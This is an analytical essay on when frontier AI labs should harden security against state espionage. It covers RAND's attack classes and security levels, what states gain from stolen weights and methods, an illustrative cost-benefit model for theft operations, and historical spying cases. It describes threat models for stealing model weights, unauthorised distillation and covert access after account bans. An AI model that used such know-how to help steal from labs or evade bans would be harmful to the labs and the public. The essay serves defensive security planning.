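# State espionage against AI labs before their models become dangerous, and what it means for security schedules

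## The argument and the terms it needs

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models and research methods have commercial and strategic value, so their security staff have to plan against foreign governments as well as criminals. Much of that planning involves deciding when the lab must be able to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

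A lab can schedule strong security according to what its models can do, so that protection is in place by the time a stolen copy could help someone cause a catastrophe. It can also schedule security according to when a foreign intelligence service is likely to try to steal the models. A service that wants them for economic or strategic reasons may start trying long before they are dangerous, so a lab that tracks only dangerous capability may secure them too late.

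Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as revised on 19 October 2026, set 1 July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of the company's internal systems against theft and tampering. The company also thought it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, in fields that include weapons development and AI itself. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions of the plan, said that the company might "at some point in the future" become a target of the best-resourced attackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and cited the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who said that states already target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

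A lab can also tighten security too early. The strictest measures restrict how researchers work, travel and talk to each other, and may turn out to be the wrong ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench interventions that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

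### What an outsider can take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions and without having paid for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and said the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice or prevent.

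Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and they are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them to include new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training and tricks for running it more cheaply, but to exclude anything already public. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others are short enough to be overheard in a phone call. One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but their side could have used it to improve every language model it later trained. The method would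 have been useful only to a side with the computers, data and engineers to train models.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires access to the stronger model's answers, which an ordinary customer has, but not to its weights. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a way of taking a lab's capabilities when an outsider uses it without permission. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had warned of such use by AI companies based in China. A lab that sells access to its model's answers could lose some of its advantage this way even if its weights are secure.

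### Classes of attack and levels of protection

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of operation a system at each level should stop.

| Class of operation | Roughly comparable to, at most | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise; several days; $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
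| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional; several weeks; $10,000; personal attack infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; $1 million; major attack infrastructure. Or an insider with far fewer resources and real access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
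| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions; a year; $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years of work; $1 billion; state access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations |

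RAND intended SL3 to defend against crime syndicates, disgruntled employees and industrial espionage organisations. SL4 is intended to defend against the standard operations of leading state groups, which the top cyber nations can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is intended for the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most. RAND worded the SL5 definition more weakly than the others, as the table shows.

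The classes describe operations, and the same intelligence service can run operations of several classes. It may treat a lab as one OC4 target among many this year and as an OC5 target the next, because someone senior has decided that the lab matters more. Attacker interest is the priority a service gives a target, shown by the people and tools it commits and the risk it accepts. This priority therefore determines which class of operation a lab faces. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget.

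The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also declined to say which level a lab ought to reach, so the scale links protections to attackers but does not set a deadline.

A lab can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to insights as to weights, and point out that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Press reports tend to give a single level for the whole lab. In December 2026 the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The claim came from two people familiar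 with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. If it is right, the two labs have protection suited to criminals and insiders, at least one level below what they would need against routine state operations.

### Three dates

The interest date is when a state begins serious effort against a lab. "Serious" can reasonably be taken to mean an operation of class OC4 or above on RAND's scale, and a lab may well face OC4 years before it faces OC5. The danger date is when a stolen model could enable a catastrophe. The readiness date is when the defence needed to stop the attacker is working.

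All three dates are hard to pin down. Intelligence services do not announce their priorities, so outsiders have to infer the interest date from indirect evidence. The danger date depends on which catastrophe is meant. Anthropic already says its strongest models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons, and it treats automated research as a further step that may come in 2027. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, wants extreme security in place by "the point of substantial acceleration", which is also a date set by capability. The readiness date is a forecast and can change. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but in October it planned to put inference systems, the machines that run finished models, into isolated environments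 "in the near future".

Lead time is the time between deciding on a security measure and having it work. The exposure window is the period in which an attacker is trying and the defence that would stop it is not yet in place. In symbols:

readiness date = decision date + lead time

exposure window = readiness date − interest date (or zero, if the defence is ready first)

In an invented example, a security measure takes three years to put in place, a state starts a serious espionage effort in January 2026, and models become dangerous in January 2029. A lab that schedules by the danger date can start work in January 2026 and finish on schedule, but the state will have had three years to attack before the measure is in place. To leave no such window, the lab would have had to start in January 2023. If the interest date and the danger date are close together, scheduling by either one gives nearly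 the same start date, and the dispute matters much less in practice.

An early window can lead to damage after it closes, because someone who breaks in while the models are harmless may still be inside when they become dangerous. RAND noted that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who stay in a network for long periods, go undiscovered for years.

### Interest, attempt and success

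Interest means that an intelligence service treats the lab as a priority. An attempt is an operation the service runs against the lab, such as a break-in or the recruitment of an employee. Success means that the state obtains what it wanted. A proven theft shows that there was an attempt, and an attempt shows at least some interest, though perhaps not much, since a state group that sends a lab a routine phishing email has hardly made it a top priority. Interest does not show that there was an attempt, nor does an attempt show that the state succeeded.

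Even so, people use evidence for one of these as evidence for another. OpenAI's reported hiring from the CIA shows that the company expects serious attackers. A report that the labs are near SL3 helps estimate what an attempt might achieve. Neither shows that any state has tried, let alone succeeded.

When RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks were, it counted an attack as "successful" if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker would need several more steps to get them. It also told the experts to imagine that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. A high feasibility score in that exercise therefore doesn't show that a state could steal a frontier model.

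Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a publicly known theft is therefore only weak evidence that no theft has happened. But an argument that relies on secret thefts still needs other evidence for them, because the lack of public reports is not evidence that any occurred.

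### The argument in premises

The case for hardening early goes like this:

1. States value frontier models for reasons other than catastrophic misuse.
2. That value already justifies serious effort to steal from the labs.
3. Hardening a lab against such effort takes years.
4. Stolen information cannot be recalled.

Therefore a lab should time its hardening by attacker interest, and should not wait for its models to approach dangerous capability.

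Premise 1 is only about motive. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says something close to it, describing model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, "including well-resourced state actors". Premise 2 adds a claim about timing with the word "already". One can accept that states have the motive and still doubt that they are already making the effort, since an intelligence service has many other targets and even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations.

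The order of the dates matters because of premise 3. If a lab could harden itself in a few weeks, it could wait for signs of a serious attacker and then respond, leaving itself exposed only briefly. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the work towards it might take years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any lab that thinks it may eventually need the highest levels to plan now for the slowest items, such as buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers.

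Premise 4, that the owner cannot get the information back, has a precedent of sorts. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model and a Mistral model. It named no state behind either leak. The premise does not imply that the information stays valuable. Some insights give an advantage for a few weeks before others find them independently or something better replaces them, and some give one for years.

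The conclusion also rests on a judgement outside the four premises, which is that losing a model that is not yet dangerous does enough harm to be worth preventing. A company might accept this on commercial grounds alone. For everyone else, the case depends mostly on what the theft makes possible later, such as a state using stolen insights to train a more capable model of its own.

The opposing view is that security should increase with the harm a stolen model could do. For example, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company tightened the protection of its weights because it expected coming models to approach a dangerous-capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. On this view, a company should weigh the theft of a less capable model like any other business risk, and the most burdensome protections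 should wait until a stolen model could do enough harm to justify them.

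## What a state gains by stealing from an AI lab

Premise 1 is that states value frontier models for reasons other than catastrophic misuse. Whether a government would gain from a theft depends on what it steals and what it already has. Stolen weights are of little use to a country without the computers to run them, but such a country could still use a memo about a lab's plans.

### Running a stolen model

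The most obvious gain is a working model, which the state can run as it is or adapt with further training. Running it for a few hundred engineers or analysts takes far less hardware than running a public service with millions of users.

Selling public access would probably be a poor use of a stolen model. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, argues that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips and economies of scale. Selling access would also expose the theft, because a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any service it suspected. The state's own ministries, armed forces and intelligence services are more likely users.

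Some military users already want what ordinary models can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted, includes two cases from China involving its Claude models. In one, a user was working on a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude drafted a specification for the fire-control software, which aims the weapon and times its response, and then a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. After each draft, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next version. Anthropic assessed that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer preparing a proposal for the Chinese navy, but said it could not attribute the activity to a specific entity or actor.

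The other user built about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defences. The software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them. It also ranked targets and assigned jamming flights to them over campaigns lasting several days. The software went through 12 versions, and partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and missile batteries. Anthropic assessed that this user was a defence researcher based in China. Account data and flagged content indicated links to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences.

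Both projects were conventional weapons work, not the biological weapons or automated research that safety frameworks are meant to guard against. Neither user had access to Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The two cases are therefore decent evidence that people close to the Chinese military find models of ordinary capability useful.

They are weaker evidence that anyone would steal to get it, since both users got it by opening accounts. Anthropic banned them, but a ban may not keep a user out for long. In May 2026 it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access from countries it does not serve, and the operator was back within days. An intelligence service that can get a model's help through a disguised subscription has less reason to run an expensive operation to steal the weights.

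A stolen copy offers a government privacy and freedom from refusals, but it can get both from an open model, one whose developer has published the weights. A military planner who uses Claude is showing an American company which targets in Taiwan are on the list. Running a model on the planner's own network avoids this. Freedom from refusals may come to matter more, because Anthropic has recently added filters meant to block work on weapons. The air-defence user was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, the Chinese military already uses American open models. So the gain from stealing a model is only the difference between that model and the best one the state could run privately without stealing.

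### Saving the cost of training

A state that steals a model also avoids paying to train it. The training costs RAND cited in 2024 are probably too low for 2026 models, because the computing power used for frontier training grows roughly fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

Published training costs also tend to leave out the research behind a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A state that steals the finished weights avoids the failed experiments as well as the final run.

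Stealing a model saves a state the full cost of training only if the state would otherwise have paid for a comparable model. A government that never intended to train one gains a model but saves no money. If a country's companies were about to train something similar, its government saves some money, but the more important gain is probably having the model months sooner.

### Methods, unreleased models and plans

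Stolen methods can be worth more than a stolen model to a state that trains its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. If that average still holds, a state that acquired a full year's worth of methods it lacked could benefit roughly as much as if it had tripled its training chips. This is a large gain for a country that cannot buy the chips it wants, and it applies to every model the country trains until better methods replace the stolen ones.

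A thief who cannot train models could still sell a method or pass it to someone better equipped. Stealing the weights does not usually provide the methods. Banerjee thinks a thief could learn the model's architecture from the weights but not much else, unless the lab had trained the model on its own internal documents. The thief could then ask the model for the secrets. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to reach the weights would have taken many of the methods too.

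A state can use a public model by posing as an ordinary customer, but it can't do this with an unreleased one. The Cipher Brief article argues that unreleased models are the most valuable target because they are the most advanced and could strengthen a rival's military, hacking and AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes a lab's research five times faster, which a thief could use to speed up its own research. A thief with fewer chips for experiments would surely gain less, but such a model would still be more valuable than one that only answers questions well.

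An intelligence service can learn something useful about an unreleased model without copying it. A government that stole only the test results would learn what its rival will soon be able to do. The Cipher Brief article warns that Chinese hackers could know more about American labs' internal models than American security officials do.

A state can also gain from stealing a lab's plans. The lab's email and planning documents might contain release dates, chip orders, details of negotiations with governments and weak points in its security. A state can benefit from these without AI hardware if it has people who can read them and officials who will act on what they find.

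Anthropic describes an operation of this type against the drone industry. A group whose methods and targets the company considers consistent with Russian state espionage copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The group also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, spent several days taking it apart, and recovered the parts list, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The operation shows that a state service will put real effort into stealing and studying commercial engineering files, although drones matter a great deal to Russia's war in Ukraine and a language model may not matter as much to any government.

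### Discoveries with direct intelligence value

In December 2026 it became public that AI labs also hold findings that a code-breaking agency would want. The NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, warned on 2 December that discoveries by frontier AI companies posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA told agencies that work with national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand both conventional computers and future quantum computers. In a separate statement with two other government bodies, the NSA said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems.

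OpenAI and Anthropic then gave a little more detail in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods. They said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat.

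Outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that the significance of the findings was unclear and they were not the theoretical results Anthropic had published earlier that week. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

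A foreign service might be able to exploit such a finding without running any AI model, although it could need a lot of ordinary computing power. It may also have plenty of material to try it on, because the NSA said that adversaries already collect encrypted information in order to decrypt it later. Better encryption can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, so a stolen code-breaking method could remain valuable for as long as the secrets in those messages do. Its value against new traffic would fall as organisations upgrade. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027.

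CBS News raised the possibility that hackers could steal code-breaking methods from the labs, but did not report that anyone had tried. The episode strengthens premise 1 by adding a motive specific to intelligence services. It is weaker evidence about timing, because someone who favours scheduling security by how dangerous models are could reply that a model able to break widely used encryption is already dangerous, and that at the time of these findings Anthropic's strongest models could, by its own account, help people make chemical or biological weapons.

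### An expected-value test

A motive is not enough for an operation to be worth running. A simple way to compare the gain with the cost is:

net gain = (probability of success × months of lead × value per month) − cost of the operation − expected cost of exposure

Months of lead means how long the thief has something better than it could have had without the theft. The expected damage from exposure is the chance that someone traces the theft to the state, multiplied by the damage that follows. Banerjee lists two kinds of damage: harm to diplomatic relations, and tighter security at the labs, which makes the next theft harder.

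An ordinary state operation against a lab's newest model, class OC4 on RAND's scale, might cost $10 million, which is RAND's upper limit for the class. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. If the operation has a 10% chance of success, success gives the state four months of lead, and each month is worth $100 million to it, the expected gain is 0.1 × 4 × $100 million, or $40 million. If there is a 20% chance of exposure and exposure does $50 million of damage to the state, the expected damage is $10 million. Subtracting that and the cost of the operation leaves the state with an expected net gain of $20 million.

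Suppose the same state could raise its chance of success to 50% with a top-priority OC5 operation, which costs $1 billion at RAND's upper limit. Its expected gain would rise to only $200 million, so it would be $810 million worse off and should send the OC4 team instead.

The result is the product of probability, months and value per month, so doubling any one of them doubles it. The value per month is the hardest to estimate because it includes military and political advantages that have no market price. Two reasonable people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten, so the table varies it and keeps everything else the same.

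| Value of one month's lead | Net gain from an OC4 operation | Net gain from an OC5 operation |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | −$10 million | −$960 million |
| $100 million | +$20 million | −$810 million |
| $500 million | +$180 million | −$10 million |
| $1 billion | +$380 million | +$990 million |

The OC4 operation breaks even when a month is worth $50 million. The OC5 operation overtakes it at about $620 million.

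Real costs may well be lower. RAND notes that a state can reuse its tools and infrastructure many times, so one more attack costs much less than developing the capability did. If the OC4 operation cost the state an extra $2 million, it would break even at $30 million a month. AI is probably pushing costs down further. Anthropic found that the Russian-linked group had automated much of its work, including rebuilding its malware whenever a security product detected it.

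A positive result does not mean that the operation will happen, because an intelligence service has a limited number of good teams and will send them wherever they gain the most. This limit matters a lot for OC5 operations, where dedicated teams tailor their research to a single target. A lab has to be worth more than the foreign ministry or weapons programme that the same team could attack instead. The limit matters less for OC4 operations, which are common. RAND cites a press report that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

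### How fast the gains fade

The best argument against premise 1 is that stealing a frontier model gives a state only a temporary advantage, because it could soon download a comparable open model for free, legally and with no risk of exposure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the frontier by about four months, the figure used in the example.

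Even four months is a high estimate, because it assumes the thief has the weights on the first day and can use them at once. If theft and setup take three months, only one month of lead remains, and the OC4 operation in the example loses $10 million.

A shortage of chips makes the theft less worthwhile. Suppose the state has enough hardware for only a quarter of the people who could make good use of the model, and the value falls in proportion, to $25 million a month. The operation then loses $10 million even with the full four months, and $17.5 million with one. The Cipher Brief article suggests getting round American export controls on chips by using the stolen model to train smaller ones that need less hardware to run. That would recover some of the value, but a state could try something similar without stealing the weights, through distillation from a paid account.

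On these numbers, a single theft of a released model looks like a bad investment for many states, but other gains last longer. If Epoch AI's gap is measured from a model's public release, a state that steals the model three months before release gets a seven-month lead, and the profit in the example rises to $50 million.

Continued access changes the result more. An intruder who stays in the lab's systems for two years could copy each new model as it appears and stay ahead of open models for most of that time. Suppose this gives the state a 24-month lead. Suppose also that the chance of success halves to 5%, because staying hidden is harder than a single theft, and that the expected cost of exposure triples to $30 million, because repeatedly copying terabytes creates more opportunities to get caught. The expected gain is 0.05 × 24 × $100 million, or $120 million, which still leaves the state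 $80 million ahead after costs.

Methods can also stay useful longer than any one set of weights, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some keep their value for only weeks. Better methods would help a state that is short of chips get more out of the ones it has. An intruder with continued access could collect new methods as old ones lose their value, and because many of them take up little space, the lab would find the copying harder to notice.

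This reply is stronger for some states than for others. A state with its own AI developers and a fair amount of hardware, such as China, can make good use of methods and continued access, so it still has a motive to steal even if the weights are soon outdated. A state with neither cannot do much with a training method, so the objection mostly holds for models. Its remaining reasons to break in are the lab's plans, a discovery like the encryption weaknesses, or something it could sell. Banerjee mentions a possible price of more than $100 million for a model's weights, but doubts that they would be worth much to a buyer if open models were only a couple of months behind.

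### From value to the size of the operation

In every row of the table above, the state has the same skills and could send either an OC4 or an OC5 operation. It sends OC4 at $100 million a month and OC5 at $1 billion, because the target has become worth the money and the people.

The lab therefore needs SL5 security instead of SL4, even though the attacker has learned nothing new. If the Financial Times report carried by Daily Sabah is accurate, OpenAI and Anthropic are at least one level short of SL4 and two short of SL5.

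Security good enough to deter a moderately interested state may only make a very interested one spend more. Suppose a lab hardens its systems until an OC4 operation has only a 1% chance of success. At $100 million a month, the state expects to lose $16 million on the operation, so it has good reason to leave the lab alone. At $1 billion a month, it has good reason to send its best people, because it expects to gain $590 million from an OC5 operation even if the same hardening cuts that operation's chance of success from 50% to 40%.

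The value per month tends to rise as models become more capable, and so does the harm they could do. An internal model that greatly speeds up AI research would be a very attractive target and, by most labs' accounts, dangerous. To that extent, a lab that tracks dangerous capability also tracks attacker interest, and models may start to attract attackers close to the time they become dangerous.

But the value of stealing from a lab can also jump for reasons unrelated to the model. New export controls might cut a rival off from chips and make stolen methods more useful to it. A war might make a lead of several months more valuable, or an announcement about encryption might persuade a foreign minister that the labs hold secrets worth stealing. A lab's tests for dangerous capability would not detect any of these changes.

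## How early spies arrived in earlier technologies

Intelligence services stole technology long before AI labs existed, and some of those operations happened long enough ago that they can now be dated. Three dates matter for the timing argument: when a foreign service first collected anything, when the technology first worked or became dangerous, and when the public learned of the theft.

| Case | First known collection | First working or dangerous product | Public discovery |
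|---|---|---|---|
| British and American atomic bomb | September 1941 | July 1945, first test | February 1946 for a spy ring in Canada; early 1950 for Klaus Fuchs |
| Western computers, taken by East Germany | By 1970 | Already on sale | After 1989, for the full scale |
| Google (Operation Aurora) | Summer 2009 | Already in use | January 2010 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | First half of 2020 | December 2020, when Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | July 2020 |

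Soviet spies arrived almost four years before the bomb was ready, and Russian hackers arrived at least five months before the vaccines were. The East German spies and the hackers who broke into Google targeted products that customers were already using.

### The atomic bomb

In July 1941 a British committee codenamed MAUD concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Its report helped convince the American government that a bomb was feasible. Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the project from British discussions of the report, according to the American Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*.

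The news reached Moscow in September 1941, almost a year before the Americans set up the organisation that ran the Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, the likely source was John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who knew of the discussions.

The date is uncertain. Cairncross denied passing the information, and some historians think he may have done so as early as October 1940. Burrell (1998), in *Did the fifth man hand the A-bomb secret to Russia?*, quoted a memo in which a Soviet intelligence chief dated the first material to the end of 1941, and a historian's warning that such files show what the KGB wanted people to believe. Even the later date is three and a half years before the first atomic bomb test.

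The Soviet Union had a spy in place before its government was interested in building a bomb. Leading Soviet scientists doubted in 1941 that a bomb was practical, and the government decided not to start a military programme, according to the Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents. Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, suspected that the British and Americans were luring the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*. In September 1942, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) finally ordered the Academy of Sciences to restart its research and report on whether a bomb was possible.

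The spies could arrive early partly because many of them volunteered. Fuchs, a German physicist on the British project, offered to help the Soviets in late 1941, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret Manhattan Project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never identified the person. Volunteers can give a project's secrets to a state that has not yet made that project a priority.

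The bomb is poor evidence for premise 1, because the Soviet Union wanted a weapon. Moscow apparently heard about the project within about two months of the MAUD report. Even if a danger-based security schedule had treated the report as a forecast of danger and started from it, a new security system would have been far from working by then.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design nearly identical to the one the Americans had tested in 1945. The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. That is a large gain for a nuclear weapon, though modest for eight years of spying. Even with the stolen design, the Soviets still needed uranium, plutonium and factories.

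The public first heard of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa the previous September, but the Canadian government kept his defection quiet until rumours began to spread in the United States, according to the Historical Society of Ottawa. Legion Magazine reports that on 20 February Moscow admitted embassy staff had received secrets from Canadians, but said the secrets hardly mattered because Soviet technology was so advanced.

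Fuchs went on spying for years after that. MI5 investigated him when he joined Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell and found nothing incriminating. American codebreakers eventually read Soviet messages that described his meetings, but the messages were too secret to use in court. MI5 began intercepting his mail and telephone calls in July 1949 and again found nothing. According to The National Archives, his conviction rested entirely on his confession in January 1950. He had first offered to help the Soviets about eight years earlier.

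### East German industrial espionage

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran a large operation to steal Western technology, mostly for economic reasons. As the West tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced technology to the communist bloc, East Germany relied more on theft. This precedent suggests that export controls can make a rival's secrets more worth stealing.

It is also the best-measured case, because the Stasi's database of incoming material happened to survive the regime. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the database to estimate what the stolen information was worth. It looks at total factor productivity (TFP), roughly the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

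Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), the working-paper version, sets out the method. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". The two economists used the tags to match 151,627 items to 16 industries, then tested whether East Germany caught up faster in the industries where it had recently stolen more. In simplified form, they estimated:

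change in gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ East German output) + η × patent gap − θ × current gap + industry effect + year effect + error

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP, so a negative ρ means that stolen information helped East Germany catch up. The patent gap is a proxy for each side's own research. Industry effects remove lasting differences between industries, and year effects remove changes that affected all industries at once.

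The preferred estimate of ρ was −0.049. One standard deviation in the flow of stolen items was about 1.4 items per million euros of output. If an industry's flow was that much higher than usual, its gap would have narrowed by about 6.9 percentage points over the next three years.

A simple comparison could mislead if the Stasi sent more spies into industries that it expected to fall behind or catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. First, they used only the variation predicted by informants who were already active in 1970. These informants had technical careers in particular firms, so the Stasi couldn't easily move them when its priorities changed. Second, they used the loss of productive informants, who often stopped reporting probably because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger estimates (−0.066 and −0.121) than the simple comparison's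 −0.049, but neither difference was statistically significant.

They also ran a placebo test. If the stolen items merely tracked some change in West German industry, the items should also predict its productivity gap with countries that never received them. The test showed no significant effect for 18 other developed countries, apart from a weak one in the opposite direction for Luxembourg.

In the published article, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the theft. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as a gain of about 15%, worth roughly €10 billion a year. The working paper gave a much smaller estimate. Theft had narrowed the average gap in total factor productivity, which was 189% in 1989, by only 6.3 percentage points, or a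 gain of about 2% in relative productivity. There is therefore better evidence that theft helped than there is for how much it helped.

### Copied computers and the gap that stayed open

Electronics was the Stasi's main target. About two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson matched to an industry concerned computers, electronics or office machines. By 1970 East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360. In 1973 the state manufacturer Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

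Yet in 1989 West German electronics was still more than five times as productive as East German electronics. The working paper put the gap at 416%, and estimated that it would have been 562% without the theft. By that estimate, theft left East German productivity in electronics at about 19% of the West German level instead of about 15%.

Obtaining the material was also slow. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered useful material between May and September 1988, and the Stasi recorded the request as only partly met.

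Glitz and Meyersson consider East Germany's theft programme a success, though they found that theft tended to displace the country's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis judges the whole programme a failure, because secrecy clashed with the openness that research needs. Both judgements can be right, since East Germany was better off than it would have been without stealing but was still far behind.

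The technology the Soviet Union stole also often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017), and less advanced economies generally struggle to build stolen technology into their own industries. Glitz and Meyersson likewise found that East Germany gained most from espionage in the industries where it was closest to West Germany's technological frontier.

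Even so, the Stasi kept stealing until the end, and it received more material in 1988 than in any earlier year on record. A state may think theft is worthwhile even when it has little chance of catching up, so poor results are not a good reason to expect an intelligence service to lose interest.

### Google and the vaccine laboratories

Google detected an intrusion in mid-December 2009 and disclosed it on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China* (2010). The hackers had taken some of its intellectual property and attacked at least twenty other large companies. The Washington Times (2010) dated the start of the campaign, known as Operation Aurora, to summer 2009, which would be about six months before Google's disclosure.

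Google traced the attack to China. Villeneuve (2010) noted in *Google's New Approach* that the Chinese government's role was still unclear, and that the hackers had also tried to break into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. If a state was behind the attack, it may have wanted more than commercial secrets. Google was already one of the world's largest internet companies, so the attack supports premise 1 but isn't an example of spies arriving early.

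The vaccine case is more useful for timing. On 16 July 2020 Britain and Canada, with American support, warned that a hacking group called APT29 was targeting organisations involved in developing COVID-19 vaccines. *APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development*, an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the group as almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services. Canada's signals intelligence agency said the hackers had used the techniques it was warning about "throughout 2020" (CSE, 2020). In May, American agencies had accused Chinese hackers of targeting vaccine research (Washington Examiner, *UK says Russian hackers attacked COVID-19 vaccine research firms*).

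The American government believed the Russian hackers wanted to speed up their own country's vaccine, not sabotage anyone else's. Officials suggested that the hackers had not had much success, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (2020).

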